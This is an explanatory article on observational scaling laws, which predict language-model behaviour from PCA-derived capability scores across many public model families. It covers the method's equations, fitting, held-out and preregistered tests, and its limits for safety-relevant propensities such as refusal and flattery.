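# Observational scaling: predicting safety-relevant behaviour from the capabilities of many public AI models

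## What is observational scaling, and why pool models from different families?

Observational scaling is a way to predict a language model's behaviour from its capabilities without training new models. A researcher takes several dozen public models from different developers, summarises the general ability of each in one or a few numbers, and fits a curve that links those numbers to some other behaviour. The name and the method come from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024).

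Observational scaling is meant to get around the cost of training models. Suppose a researcher suspects that more capable models are better at talking people into false beliefs, and wants to know whether the next generation will be even better at it. The clean experiment is to train a series of models that differ only in scale and test each one. But the largest models are the ones that matter for a forecast, and most research groups cannot afford to train them.

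Developers often release a model in several sizes, all trained with nearly the same recipe. Such a set is called a model family. Meta's Llama 2, for example, comes with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Ruan and colleagues say a family usually has three to five sizes, which they consider too few for reliable predictions. A straight line has two unknowns, so fitting one to three models leaves only one point to check it with, and fitting a curve with three unknowns leaves none.

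### Ordinary scaling laws

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text (the next token) across an enormous collection of documents. The result is called a base model. Later training, such as instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and safety training, is called post-training. The usual measure of a model's scale is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train it. A common estimate is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Llama 2 7B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs.

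An ordinary scaling law relates this quantity to a model's error:

log(error) = *a* + *b* log(compute)

The slope *b* is negative, because error falls as compute grows. If *b* is −0.3 (with logarithms to base 10), ten times the compute halves the error. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the smaller models in one family, then extend the line to predict the error of a larger one. Both values are specific to that family, and another developer's training recipe will generally produce different ones.

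In the original laws, error meant the loss on unseen text, which measures how little probability a model gave to the words that actually came next. Loss has no upper limit. But most of what people want to know about a model comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and benchmark scores lie between 0 and 1, as Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. A power law can predict values outside that range. If a model gets 75% of the questions wrong, the law above implies that a model with a tenth of the compute would get 150% of them wrong.

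The standard repair is a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

accuracy = σ(α + β log(compute)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression inside the brackets is still a straight line, but it now gives the log-odds of a right answer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated such a slope for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That would raise a model's score from 30% to about 49%, but from 90% to only about 95%.

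Besides the arithmetic, the way models improve is a reason to expect a logistic curve. Weak models score at chance level whatever their size. Scores then rise quickly, and progress slows near the top because the remaining questions are hard or faulty. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tasks that don't follow this pattern, where accuracy levels off early or even gets worse with scale. On 66 tasks, logistic laws missed the true accuracy by 3.56% on average, compared with 1.99% for a neural network trained to do the forecasting. The logistic curve is therefore a reasonable default, but it is unreliable for a task whose results nobody has plotted.

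### Two early attempts

Lukas Finnveden made an early forecast of this kind in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), using OpenAI's published results for eight sizes of GPT-3 on benchmarks in eleven categories. The post extrapolates from the models' loss rather than their size, because all eight had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which is an inefficient use of compute. It rescales each score so that 0 means guessing and 1 means the maximum, and plots the results against loss. It then uses a published scaling law to predict a bigger model's loss.

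Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves, and thought the S-curves gave the more sensible central estimate. Performance in most categories had risen at similar, fairly steady rates, but performance in arithmetic and unscrambling words had stayed flat at first and then risen sharply. Finnveden acknowledges that with noisy data, it is hard to tell where an S-curve will bend until many points lie beyond the bend. Two follow-up posts, collected with the first in Finnveden (2023), compare the extrapolations with the results of later models, including Google's PaLM and PaLM-2 as well as GPT-4.

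Those first curves all came from one family. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen plotted public models from different families together against training compute. According to Kearns, Owen found that a logistic link between compute and benchmark score was the most accurate. Pooling families solves the problem of too few data points, but it assumes that the same amount of compute produces about the same ability, whichever developer uses it.

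### Why compute is a poor common scale

It does not, and the gap can be very large. Ruan and colleagues list the estimated compute and MMLU scores of the base models they collected. MMLU is a set of four-option exam questions, so guessing earns about 25%. Three pairs from that list show this gap.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOPs) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | EleutherAI | 2.2 × 10²² | 26% |
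| phi-2 | Microsoft | 2.3 × 10²² | 58% |
| BLOOM-176B | BigScience | 3.9 × 10²³ | 31% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Alibaba | 3.4 × 10²³ | 69% |
| Llama 2 7B | Meta | 8.4 × 10²² | 44% |
| phi-1.5 | Microsoft | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 44% |

In the first two pairs, the compute is nearly equal, but one model scores more than twice as high as the other. In the last pair, the scores are equal, but Meta used about 70 times as much compute as Microsoft. Part of the explanation may be that Microsoft trained the phi models on synthetic text, which is text written by other models. The estimate leaves out the compute that went into those other models.

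The same pattern holds in a much larger sample than these hand-picked cases. Mertens and colleagues analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. Relative to a baseline group of small developers, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient at turning compute into benchmark performance, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. Even among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

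The same analysis contains the best argument for plotting performance against compute. At the frontier, compute accounts for 80–90% of performance, because the compute behind the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, far more than even a 60-fold difference in efficiency. Compute is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who only wants to forecast the best model in the world. Across all 809 models, however, compute explained just 32% of the variation in scores. A researcher on a small budget works mostly with the smaller public models, where differences in training recipe matter most.

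Some other models have training compute that is secret. OpenAI never published the figure for GPT-4, so GPT-4 has no agreed place on a plot like Owen's. Disclosure has got worse since. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found that training compute was among the topics they disclosed least about. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, gave a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOPs in 2024 and no figure in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts and dataset sizes for several of their largest systems, and compute is usually estimated from those two numbers. Outsiders can still estimate compute in other ways, but the positions of the most interesting models on the axis are then guesses.

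### Putting capability on the horizontal axis

Ruan and colleagues propose dropping compute as the common scale and measuring ability directly. Their method takes every model's results on the same ordinary benchmarks, condenses them into a few capability scores, and plots the behaviour of interest against those scores. A curve fitted this way is an observational scaling law.

This scheme compares models by the capabilities they reached, so it doesn't matter that Meta needed 70 times Microsoft's compute to get the same score. The scores need to draw on several benchmarks because families differ in what they are good at as well as in how good they are. For example, phi-2 is far ahead of Pythia-12B on MMLU, but scores 53% to Pythia's 68% on XWinograd, a multilingual test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

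Pooling families mostly gives the researcher more models and a wider range of compute. The three Llama 2 models span a tenfold range, while the 77 base models that Ruan and colleagues collected from 21 families span a range of more than 40,000-fold. With that many points, a rise that looks like a sudden jump in one family can turn out to be a steep but smooth curve. Researchers can also include closed models, since anyone who can put questions to a model can score it.

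Pooling relies on Ruan and colleagues' assumption that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. If so, one curve should relate capability to performance on the target task for every family, and two models with equal capability scores should do equally well, regardless of who made them or how. This sounds plausible for a hard coding task, but it is much less obvious for other things a safety researcher might want to predict.

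### Abilities and propensities

Safety-relevant behaviour is anything a model does that bears on whether it causes harm, and it comes in two kinds. An ability is something a model can do, such as writing a message that changes a reader's mind. A propensity is something a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as manipulating that reader when it could have made an honest argument. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* and offer tests for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to answering as an expert on subjects the model knows nothing about. They cite the European Union's code of practice for AI as one of several sources that call for attention to propensities as well as capabilities.

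Test results often mix capability with inclination. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that communicates very well but has little inclination to manipulate. It may do badly on a persuasion test, and someone who saw only the score could mistake it for a poor communicator.

A method that predicts abilities might fail on propensities, mainly because developers don't all want the same propensities. Every developer wants a model that codes and reasons better, so abilities tend to rise together, and a few capability scores can stand in for many of them. But how readily a model refuses a request or flatters its user depends heavily on choices developers make in post-training. Two developers with equally capable models can choose differently, and then a curve based on capability alone can't predict both models'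 behaviour correctly.

A model's propensities can even change without retraining. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families towards one end or the other of four propensities, including risk aversion and introversion. The prompts produced measurable shifts, which changed how well the models did on tasks. This leaves open whether propensities also change with capability across released models, and they may well do so, but it shows that a capability score measured under one prompt cannot determine a model's propensities under another.

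Ruan and colleagues fitted most of their curves to base models to avoid the complications of instruction tuning, although they used post-trained models to test how well models act as agents. A study of refusal or flattery cannot avoid these complications, because nearly all the models that people talk to have been post-trained.

A logistic curve can also be the wrong shape. It only goes in one direction, which suits tests of ability because more ability never hurts. But a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model gets this wrong by taking the $10, and a reckless one by choosing the 1% chance of $500. They therefore model success by multiplying two logistic curves, one rising and one falling,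 to produce a curve that peaks at the right amount of caution. If models grew steadily more cautious as they became more capable, success on such questions would rise and then fall, but a single logistic curve fitted to the weaker models would predict that it kept rising.

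## How does it turn benchmark scores into a prediction?

Ruan and colleagues' procedure reduces each model's benchmark scores to three capability scores, then fits a logistic curve that links them to performance on the target task. An ordinary computer can do the calculations quickly, so most of the effort goes into running the new task on several dozen models.

### The table of scores

The table has a row for each of the 77 base models and a column for each of eight benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), ARC-C (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending to a short description), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), XWinograd (the same in several languages), GSM8K (maths word problems), TruthfulQA (avoiding popular falsehoods) and HumanEval (writing short programs). The models are deliberately varied. Some are general-purpose, like Llama 2, while others learned mainly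 from code, like StarCoder, or from synthetic text, like phi.

Scores are only comparable if everyone ran the test in the same way. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) notes that changing the testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points. To keep scores comparable, Ruan and colleagues took most of theirs from two public leaderboards with fixed protocols, and ran many of the missing tests themselves with standard software. For closed models such as GPT-4, which they used only in a separate analysis of post-trained models, they had to rely on the developers' published scores for everything except HumanEval.

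The choice of benchmarks depends on what is being predicted. When Ruan and colleagues predicted performance on subtraction and multiplication, they left out GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. A model that solves those problems can already do the arithmetic, so including GSM8K would have made the prediction trivial.

The next step needs a complete table of scores, and less than 1% of the scores were missing. The Falcon models, for example, have no HumanEval score. Ruan and colleagues first filled each empty cell with the benchmark's average. They then summarised each model by a single number, its position on the first principal component (explained below), used that number to predict the missing scores, and repeated these two steps until the values stopped changing. Falcon-180B therefore gets roughly the programming score that its other results would suggest, which may not match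 its actual programming ability.

This hardly matters with so few gaps, but it matters a great deal when most of the table is empty, as it usually is for recent models, because developers choose which benchmarks to report. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks, which filled only 23% of the cells. They then hid some of the known scores and used Ruan and colleagues' procedure to predict them. When they imputed the whole table first, the median error was 12.2 points, which is worse than guessing each benchmark's average (about 10 points). Restricting the procedure to the eight best-covered benchmarks cut the error to 5.9 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's own method, which uses whatever scores a model has, cut it to 4.6.

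Zeng and Papailiopoulos still consider the older method better for predicting stronger models from weaker ones, which is what Ruan and colleagues designed it to do. But a researcher using it today should probably pick a few benchmarks and run them on every model, instead of relying on whatever scores developers have published.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the models' benchmark scores differ most. On a plot of MMLU scores against GSM8K scores, for example, the points form a long, thin cloud, because models that do well on one test usually do well on the other. The first principal component (PC-1) is the long axis of that cloud. A model's position along PC-1 carries most of the information in its two scores, and its position along PC-2, which is at right angles to PC-1, carries the rest.

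With eight benchmarks the cloud has eight dimensions, but the idea is the same. PC-1 is the direction of greatest spread, PC-2 is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to PC-1, and so on. Ruan and colleagues keep the first three components and discard the other five. These are the weights they report for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | PC-1 | PC-2 | PC-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.35 |
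| MMLU | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| HellaSwag | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| HumanEval | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| ARC-C | 0.34 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| Winogrande | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| XWinograd | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.27 |

A model's PC-1 score is calculated by subtracting each benchmark's average from the model's score on it, multiplying the difference by that benchmark's weight, and adding up the results. For instance, Llama 2 70B beats Llama 2 7B by 26 points on MMLU, which adds 0.26 × 0.45, or about 0.12, to the gap between their PC-1 scores. A 17-point lead on HumanEval adds another 0.06, and a 6-point lead on TruthfulQA adds only 0.005.

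All the weights for PC-1 are positive, so it works as a weighted average, and Ruan and colleagues call it general capability. They label PC-2 "reasoning" and PC-3 "programming". However, PC-2 measures how much better a model does at mathematics and code than at the commonsense tests, relative to the average model. A weak model can therefore have a high PC-2.

Ruan and colleagues subtract each benchmark's average but do not rescale the columns to have equal spread, so benchmarks on which the models differ widely get more weight. TruthfulQA gets the least weight, and its scores don't rise steadily with scale. They fall from 48% to 33% between the smallest and largest Pythia models, but rise from 38% to 60% across the Qwen1.5 family. TruthfulQA is also the closest to a safety benchmark in the table, so this measure of general capability contains almost nothing about the one column that bears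 on honesty.

### Three equations

The method rests on three assumptions about how compute, capability and behaviour are related. Written in terms of accuracy, they are:

benchmark score − its average ≈ γ · S

S ≈ θ_f log(compute) + ν_f

log-odds of success on the target task ≈ β · S + α

S stands for the model's three capability scores. γ · S is the sum of those scores, each multiplied by its weight: γ₁S₁ + γ₂S₂ + γ₃S₃. The subscript *f* marks quantities that differ between model families.

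The benchmark equation says that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of the same few capabilities. The γs are the weights in the table above, and they are the same for every model. If this is right, three numbers should be enough to reconstruct a model's eight scores fairly well. The first three components do account for about 97% of the variance in the scores (the total squared distance of the scores from their averages), and PC-1 alone accounts for nearly 80%. Ruan and colleagues analysed the post-trained models separately and found that three components accounted for 98.6%.

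The three numbers capture 97% of the variation in the table as a whole, and the benchmarks with the widest spread contribute most to that total. The share captured for a single benchmark, such as TruthfulQA, can differ. Kearns adds that PCA does not account for measurement error, so quirks in a benchmark's wording or answer format can affect the capability scores.

Newer models seem to vary in just as few ways. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors explain more than 90% of the variance in blocks of their table with no gaps. But those blocks are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can't vary in more than five directions. Better evidence is that they predicted hidden scores most accurately with two factors.

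A straight line is only an approximation, because benchmark scores are bounded. Ruan and colleagues use a logistic curve for the target task but leave the scores on the eight input benchmarks as they are. Converting these scores to log-odds first might help a little. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this in their own method, the median error fell from 8.3% of the true score to 7.8%.

In the compute equation, each capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute within a model family. Each family has its own slope θ_f and starting level ν_f. Ruan and colleagues plotted PC-1 against compute for 12 families and found R² values between 0.94 and 1.00. (R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.) The value of 1.00 comes from Llama 2, which has only three models, so a close fit was likely anyway. Pythia and OPT, with eight sizes each, are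 more convincing, with R² values of 0.99 and 0.98. The fit is generally looser for PC-2 and PC-3.

The lines are straight, but their slopes are very different. Ten times the compute raises PC-1 by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family but by only 0.13 in OPT. The Llama 2 line reaches a PC-1 score of 0.08 at 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs, the compute used to train Llama 2 7B. The OPT line reaches that score at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, far more than the largest OPT model used. Both families come from Meta, so a family's slope depends on its training recipe and not just its developer.

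Ruan and colleagues interpret θ_f as how efficiently a family turns compute into capability. That is mostly fair, but some of the difference between families comes from the tests. OPT-66B used about 500 times as much compute as OPT-125M, yet it scored only 27% on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, and 1% on HumanEval. OPT-125M scored 26% and 0%. Both tests were too hard for the whole family. Easier questions might have revealed improvements that these tests missed, which would have made OPT's slope steeper.

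A forecast doesn't need the compute equation, because anyone with a model's benchmark scores can calculate S directly. This is why the method works for models whose compute is secret. The equation justifies treating S as a measure of scale, and the conversion to equivalent compute described below depends on it.

The prediction comes from the behaviour equation, which treats the log-odds of success on the target task as another weighted sum of the capabilities. Unlike the γs, the weights β are specific to the target, so programming can have more weight for a coding task than for a reading task. No general evidence can establish in advance that the equation's assumption holds for a new task, so it has to be tested for each one. Ruan and colleagues tested it by fitting the curve to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones.

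### Fitting the curve

To fit the curve, a researcher runs the target task on every model and rescales the results so that they run from 0 to 1, with guessing at or near 0. The next step is to find the β and α that minimise the squared gaps between the curve and the observed results. The formula in the paper has one more adjustable number, *h*:

error ≈ *h* · σ(β · S + α)

As a model gets weaker, σ approaches 1 and the error approaches *h*, so *h* is the error rate of the weakest possible model. It may be slightly below 1 if that model still gets a few answers right. Ruan and colleagues restrict *h* to between 0.8 and 1.

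The paper defines its equations in terms of errors, but its curves and plots use accuracies, where accuracy is 1 minus error. Rewritten for accuracy, the formula becomes:

accuracy ≈ (1 − *h*) + *h* · σ(β · S + α)

The signs of β and α are now reversed, so a positive β means accuracy rises with capability. The lowest possible accuracy is 1 − *h*. Replacing error with accuracy in the error formula, without changing the rest, would instead make *h* the highest possible accuracy. In most of the paper's fits *h* was 1, in which case both versions reduce to the plain logistic curve. For AgentBoard, a collection of tasks for models acting as agents, Ruan and colleagues got *h* = 0.97, which puts the lowest possible accuracy at 3%.

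The formula's floor can't exceed 20%, so raw scores on a four-option quiz, where guessing earns 25%, don't fit it without rescaling. The accuracy version also can't have a ceiling below 100%, so its curve would have the wrong shape for an attack that never succeeded on more than 60% of attempts, however capable the model.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model has capability scores of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2, and the fit has produced weights of 3, 2 and 1, with α = −0.6. Then:

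β · S + α = (3 × 0.6) + (2 × 0.1) + (1 × −0.2) − 0.6 = 1.2

If *h* is 1, the predicted accuracy is σ(1.2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 0.77. If *h* were 0.9, it would be 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.77, or about 0.79.

Using PCA to reduce the eight benchmarks to three components leaves five numbers to estimate (three weights, α and *h*). Fitting the curve to the benchmarks directly would require estimating ten. A bigger problem is that the benchmarks mostly rise and fall together, so many different sets of eight weights would fit the existing models about equally well but give different predictions for a new one. Keeping only three components rules out most of those sets.

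It does not remove the problem entirely. Each capability score is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so we can calculate how much each benchmark contributes to a prediction. For AgentBench, another set of agent tasks, the largest weights are 2.63 for HumanEval and 2.34 for MMLU, which makes sense for tasks that involve a lot of code. For three-digit subtraction, however, the largest weight is 34.27 for XWinograd, the multilingual pronoun test.

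The fitted weights are a poor guide to which skills a task requires, at least when a minor component dominates. The formula for subtraction puts a weight of 39.55 on PC-3, compared with 5.98 on PC-1. The weight on PC-3 is so large because the models differ little along that component. It also magnifies the effect of the benchmarks that make up PC-3, so the predictions can still be good, but they are sensitive to small changes in those benchmark scores. Where the curve is steepest, one extra point on XWinograd, a test of pronoun resolution, would raise the predicted score on subtraction from 50% to about 58%, although subtraction doesn't involve resolving pronouns.

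Models held back to test a forecast must stay out of every step, including the gap-filling and the PCA. Otherwise information about these strong models leaks into the capability scores, and the forecast looks better than it is. Ruan and colleagues follow this rule, so the components in their forecasts differ slightly from those they report for the full set of models.

### Converting capability into compute

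The value of β · S + α has no natural unit, so a figure like 1.2 is hard to interpret. Ruan and colleagues therefore convert it into the training compute that a model from a familiar reference family, Llama 2, would need to do equally well.

The conversion relies on the compute equation. If each capability is linear in log compute within a family, then a weighted sum of capabilities must be too. So for models in the reference family:

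β · S + α ≈ *w* log₁₀(compute) + *b*

The researcher finds *w* and *b* by fitting a straight line to the reference family's models. Another model's value is then converted to the compute at which the line reaches that value.

Continuing the invented example, suppose the reference family follows the line 1.5 · log₁₀(C) − 34.5. Setting this equal to 1.2 gives log₁₀(C) = (1.2 + 34.5) / 1.5 = 23.8. The model's equivalent compute is 10^23.8, or about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOPs. If its developer spent 10²³ FLOPs, then for this task its recipe was about six times as efficient as the reference family's.

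The paper's fitted curve for accuracy at unscrambling words is σ(2.00*x* − 6.11), where *x* is the base-10 logarithm of equivalent compute in units of 10²¹ FLOPs. It gives about 9% accuracy at the compute of Llama 2 7B, 44% at that of Llama 2 70B, and 85% at ten times the compute of Llama 2 70B.

The conversion relabels the axis without changing the predictions. The value for a model such as GPT-4 is not an estimate of its actual training compute. The value also changes with the task, because β does, so a model that is unusually good at code will have more equivalent compute on a programming task than on a reading task. Values far above that of Llama 2 70B call for particular caution, because the reference line is based on only three models, none larger than that one.

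### Where family drops out

Of the three equations, only the compute equation has the model-family subscript *f*. The behaviour equation uses the same β and α for every family, so it assumes that family affects behaviour only through capability.

The benchmark equation has no *f* either, so it assumes that a given score means the same thing in every family. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, would violate this assumption. A contaminated model's capability scores would be too high, so the formula would probably overestimate its performance on the target task.

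A later paper, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025), argues that a single global curve can't describe such varied model families, and gives each family its own hidden set of strengths. A model's skills are the sum of its family's strengths and the effects of its size and training data, and those effects are the same in every family. The paper also fits a logistic curve to every benchmark, with a floor at the score for guessing, so that predictions stay within the range of possible scores, which a straight line doesn't guarantee. It still assumes that family affects a benchmark result only through skills, so two models with equal skills get the same expected score.

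Safety training can make this assumption false, since developers of equally capable models can make different choices about refusal. Suppose two chat models have identical capability scores, but one complies with 5% of dangerous requests and the other with 60%. A curve fitted to models like these will pass near the average, about 33%, and be badly wrong about both. The original fits to base models can't reveal this problem.

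Collecting more model families would give a more precise estimate of the average developer's behaviour at each level of capability, but no better idea of what a particular developer had chosen. Keeping more principal components would help only if some benchmark in the table reflected that choice, and none of the eight measures whether a model refuses. Adding a refusal benchmark might well improve the predictions, but S would then measure safety training as well as capability.

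## How well has it predicted the abilities of models it was not fitted on?

Observational scaling has predicted the abilities of models it was not fitted on fairly well. In Ruan and colleagues' main tests in 2024, curves fitted to weaker models typically came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the scores of stronger ones. Curves based on training compute missed by more than twice as much. Later studies have tried harder problems, such as forecasting the abilities of models that nobody has built yet, with more mixed results.

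Ruan and colleagues' tests involve prediction only in a narrow sense, because somebody must already have trained the model and run the ordinary benchmarks on it. These predictions are useful when the target task is expensive to run, but we can't use them to predict how good next year's models will be.

### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 base models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, and tested the curves on the other 30. They chose to predict scores on four tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent", meaning that small models score near chance and scores rise sharply at some larger scale. If such a jump is a real discontinuity, no curve fitted below it can predict what happens above it. The tasks, which came from a large collection of unusual tests called BIG-Bench, were unscrambling words, answering questions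 in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers.

On the two arithmetic tasks, many of the weaker models under the usual compute limit could already do the sums almost perfectly, which left little to predict. The researchers therefore made the test harder by fitting those curves only to models with a quarter of that limit or less, and they also dropped GSM8K from the inputs.

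The table gives the size of a typical miss on the held-out models, in percentage points. (It is the square root of the mean squared error in the paper.)

| Task | Capability scores | Training compute | Parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 5 | 11 | 27 |
| Questions in Persian | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 13 | 27 | 72 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 11 | 33 | 53 |

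Capability scores predicted better than compute in every row, but compute is sometimes a very weak baseline. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, guessing 50% for every model would give an error of about 29 points, which is smaller than the compute curve's error on multiplication. The errors in the first column are more informative than the gap between the columns. They show that the jumps were steep but smooth, and that data from models scoring just above chance was enough to predict roughly where the jumps would occur.

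The method did much worse at predicting how well models transcribe text into the phonetic alphabet, a task outside the main four. Its predictions missed by 31 points, compared with 65 for predictions based on compute. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their eight benchmarks don't cover the skill involved.

The results also depend on the number of principal components. Ruan and colleagues used three partly because three gave the best predictions on held-out models in most of their experiments. On subtraction, predictions from one or two components would have missed by 60 points, far worse than predictions from compute, and predictions from four would have missed by 22. The table shows the best of several versions of the method, and a researcher who had to choose one before seeing the held-out results might have done worse.

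The choice of cutoff matters less. Ruan and colleagues varied it, setting it first by compute and then by accuracy, which gave eight comparisons over the four tasks. Capability scores predicted clearly better than compute in six of them, equally well in one, and worse on the Persian questions with the compute cutoff.

An alternative is to extrapolate from compute within one model family, which avoids mixing models trained in different ways. Ruan and colleagues tried this with Qwen1.5 on the two language tasks and OPT on the two arithmetic tasks. Each family gave an accurate forecast for one task and a poor one for the other. They concluded that this method usually needs at least five models from the same family, and few families have that many.

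### Agents and chain-of-thought

Ruan and colleagues tested post-trained models, including closed ones, on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the top 10% of models and fitted the curve to the rest. The held-out models included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were off by about 1.5 points on AgentBench and about 6 on AgentBoard. There is no compute baseline because the developers never published the compute figures.

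These predictions are good, but they cover very few models. On AgentBoard, a version with four components overfitted, matching the weaker models more closely than any other version but missing GPT-4 by about 13 points. When Ruan and colleagues held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the curve somewhat underestimated the strong ones.

They also predicted how much a technique would help as models improve. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without it and another to scores with it, using only the weaker models, and left GSM8K out of the capability scores. With *x* as the base-10 logarithm of Llama 2-equivalent compute, in units of 10²¹ FLOPs, the curves were:

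accuracy without chain-of-thought = σ(1.09*x* − 4.77)

accuracy with chain-of-thought = σ(2.04*x* − 5.53)

At the compute of Llama 2 7B, the curves predict 6% without chain-of-thought and 17% with it, a gain of about 10 points. At the compute of Llama 2 70B, they predict 17% and 61%, a gain of about 44 points. Someone who tested chain-of-thought only on small models and assumed a constant gain would have badly underestimated its effect on larger ones. On the held-out models, the chain-of-thought curve missed by about 7 points, compared with 19 for predictions based on compute.

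Compute predicted results better on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from the same collection, and its predictions were reasonable with and without chain-of-thought. Ruan and colleagues think averaging over many tasks removed much of the noise. Capability scores therefore seem to have a larger advantage over compute on a single narrow task than on a broad average.

### Predictions registered in advance

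Researchers can bias a held-out test by choosing what to hold out and which version to report. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them four months later. By 1 September they had collected 20 newer base models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B.

The formulas still worked on the newer models. In the updated results, which include those models, predictions from capability scores were off by about 6 points on unscrambling words, 6 on the Persian questions, 11 on subtraction and 10 on multiplication. Predictions from compute were off by 11, 14, 25 and 35. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction for GSM8K without chain-of-thought was somewhat off, though still closer than the one from compute. In July they corrected an unspecified "minor issue", which changed their results slightly, so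 the check may not have used exactly the numbers published in May.

This is the best evidence that the method works for predicting abilities, because nobody could have tuned the formulas to models that did not yet exist. But four months is a short time, and most of the new models, such as Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Yi-1.5, were successors to models already in the sample.

Ruan and colleagues also fitted new curves for three harder benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, and BIG-Bench Hard. They made this test easier by choosing cutoffs that included enough models with scores above chance, and by skipping benchmarks where their open models could do almost nothing. But they also excluded MMLU-Pro because MMLU would have predicted it too easily, which made the test harder. Predictions from capability scores were off by 3, 5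 and 4 points respectively, and predictions from compute by 5, 11 and 16. The GPQA scores were all low, so a 3-point error there is less impressive than it sounds.

### Forecasting models that do not exist yet

To forecast a future model's performance, a researcher also has to predict its capability score. The scores of the best available models had risen along a nearly straight line over time, so Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) extended that line to a future date. They then used a logistic curve to convert the predicted score into a benchmark result.

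They compared six methods. Two predict the benchmark score directly from either release date or training compute. The other four use date or compute to predict a capability score, then use that to predict the benchmark score. The capability score is either PC-1 or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers and pick the better one. Elo ratings exist for almost every leading model, including closed ones, and have no ceiling.

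Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups and tested each method on six benchmarks. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They began with the easier half of the problem, predicting a benchmark score for a model whose capability score is already known. They left the target benchmark out of PC-1 each time, so that its scores weren't used to predict themselves. The average error was 6.8 points with PC-1, 8.0 with Elo, 10.2 with compute and 14.6 with release date. This supports Ruan and colleagues' main finding, with a different team, different benchmarks and only one component.

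They then tested the complete methods only on frontier models. A model counted as frontier if no earlier model had beaten it or, for the compute methods, if no model with less compute had beaten it.

| Method | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Date → PC-1 → benchmark | 8.2 |
| Date → Elo → benchmark | 9.5 |
| Compute → PC-1 → benchmark | 10.5 |
| Compute → benchmark | 11.9 |
| Date → benchmark | 12.5 |
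| Compute → Elo → benchmark | 19.7 |

Using a capability score as an intermediate step improved predictions in three of four cases. But the ranking of methods is uncertain because there are few frontier models and some test periods lasted only about two months. A method that did well over two months could still predict badly a year ahead.

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used date and Elo, since many closed models lack the benchmark results needed to calculate PC-1. Their main target was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. Scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the team's simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. They therefore forecast two scores for January 2026, 54% for models in a simple scaffold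 and 87% for the best result anyone would achieve.

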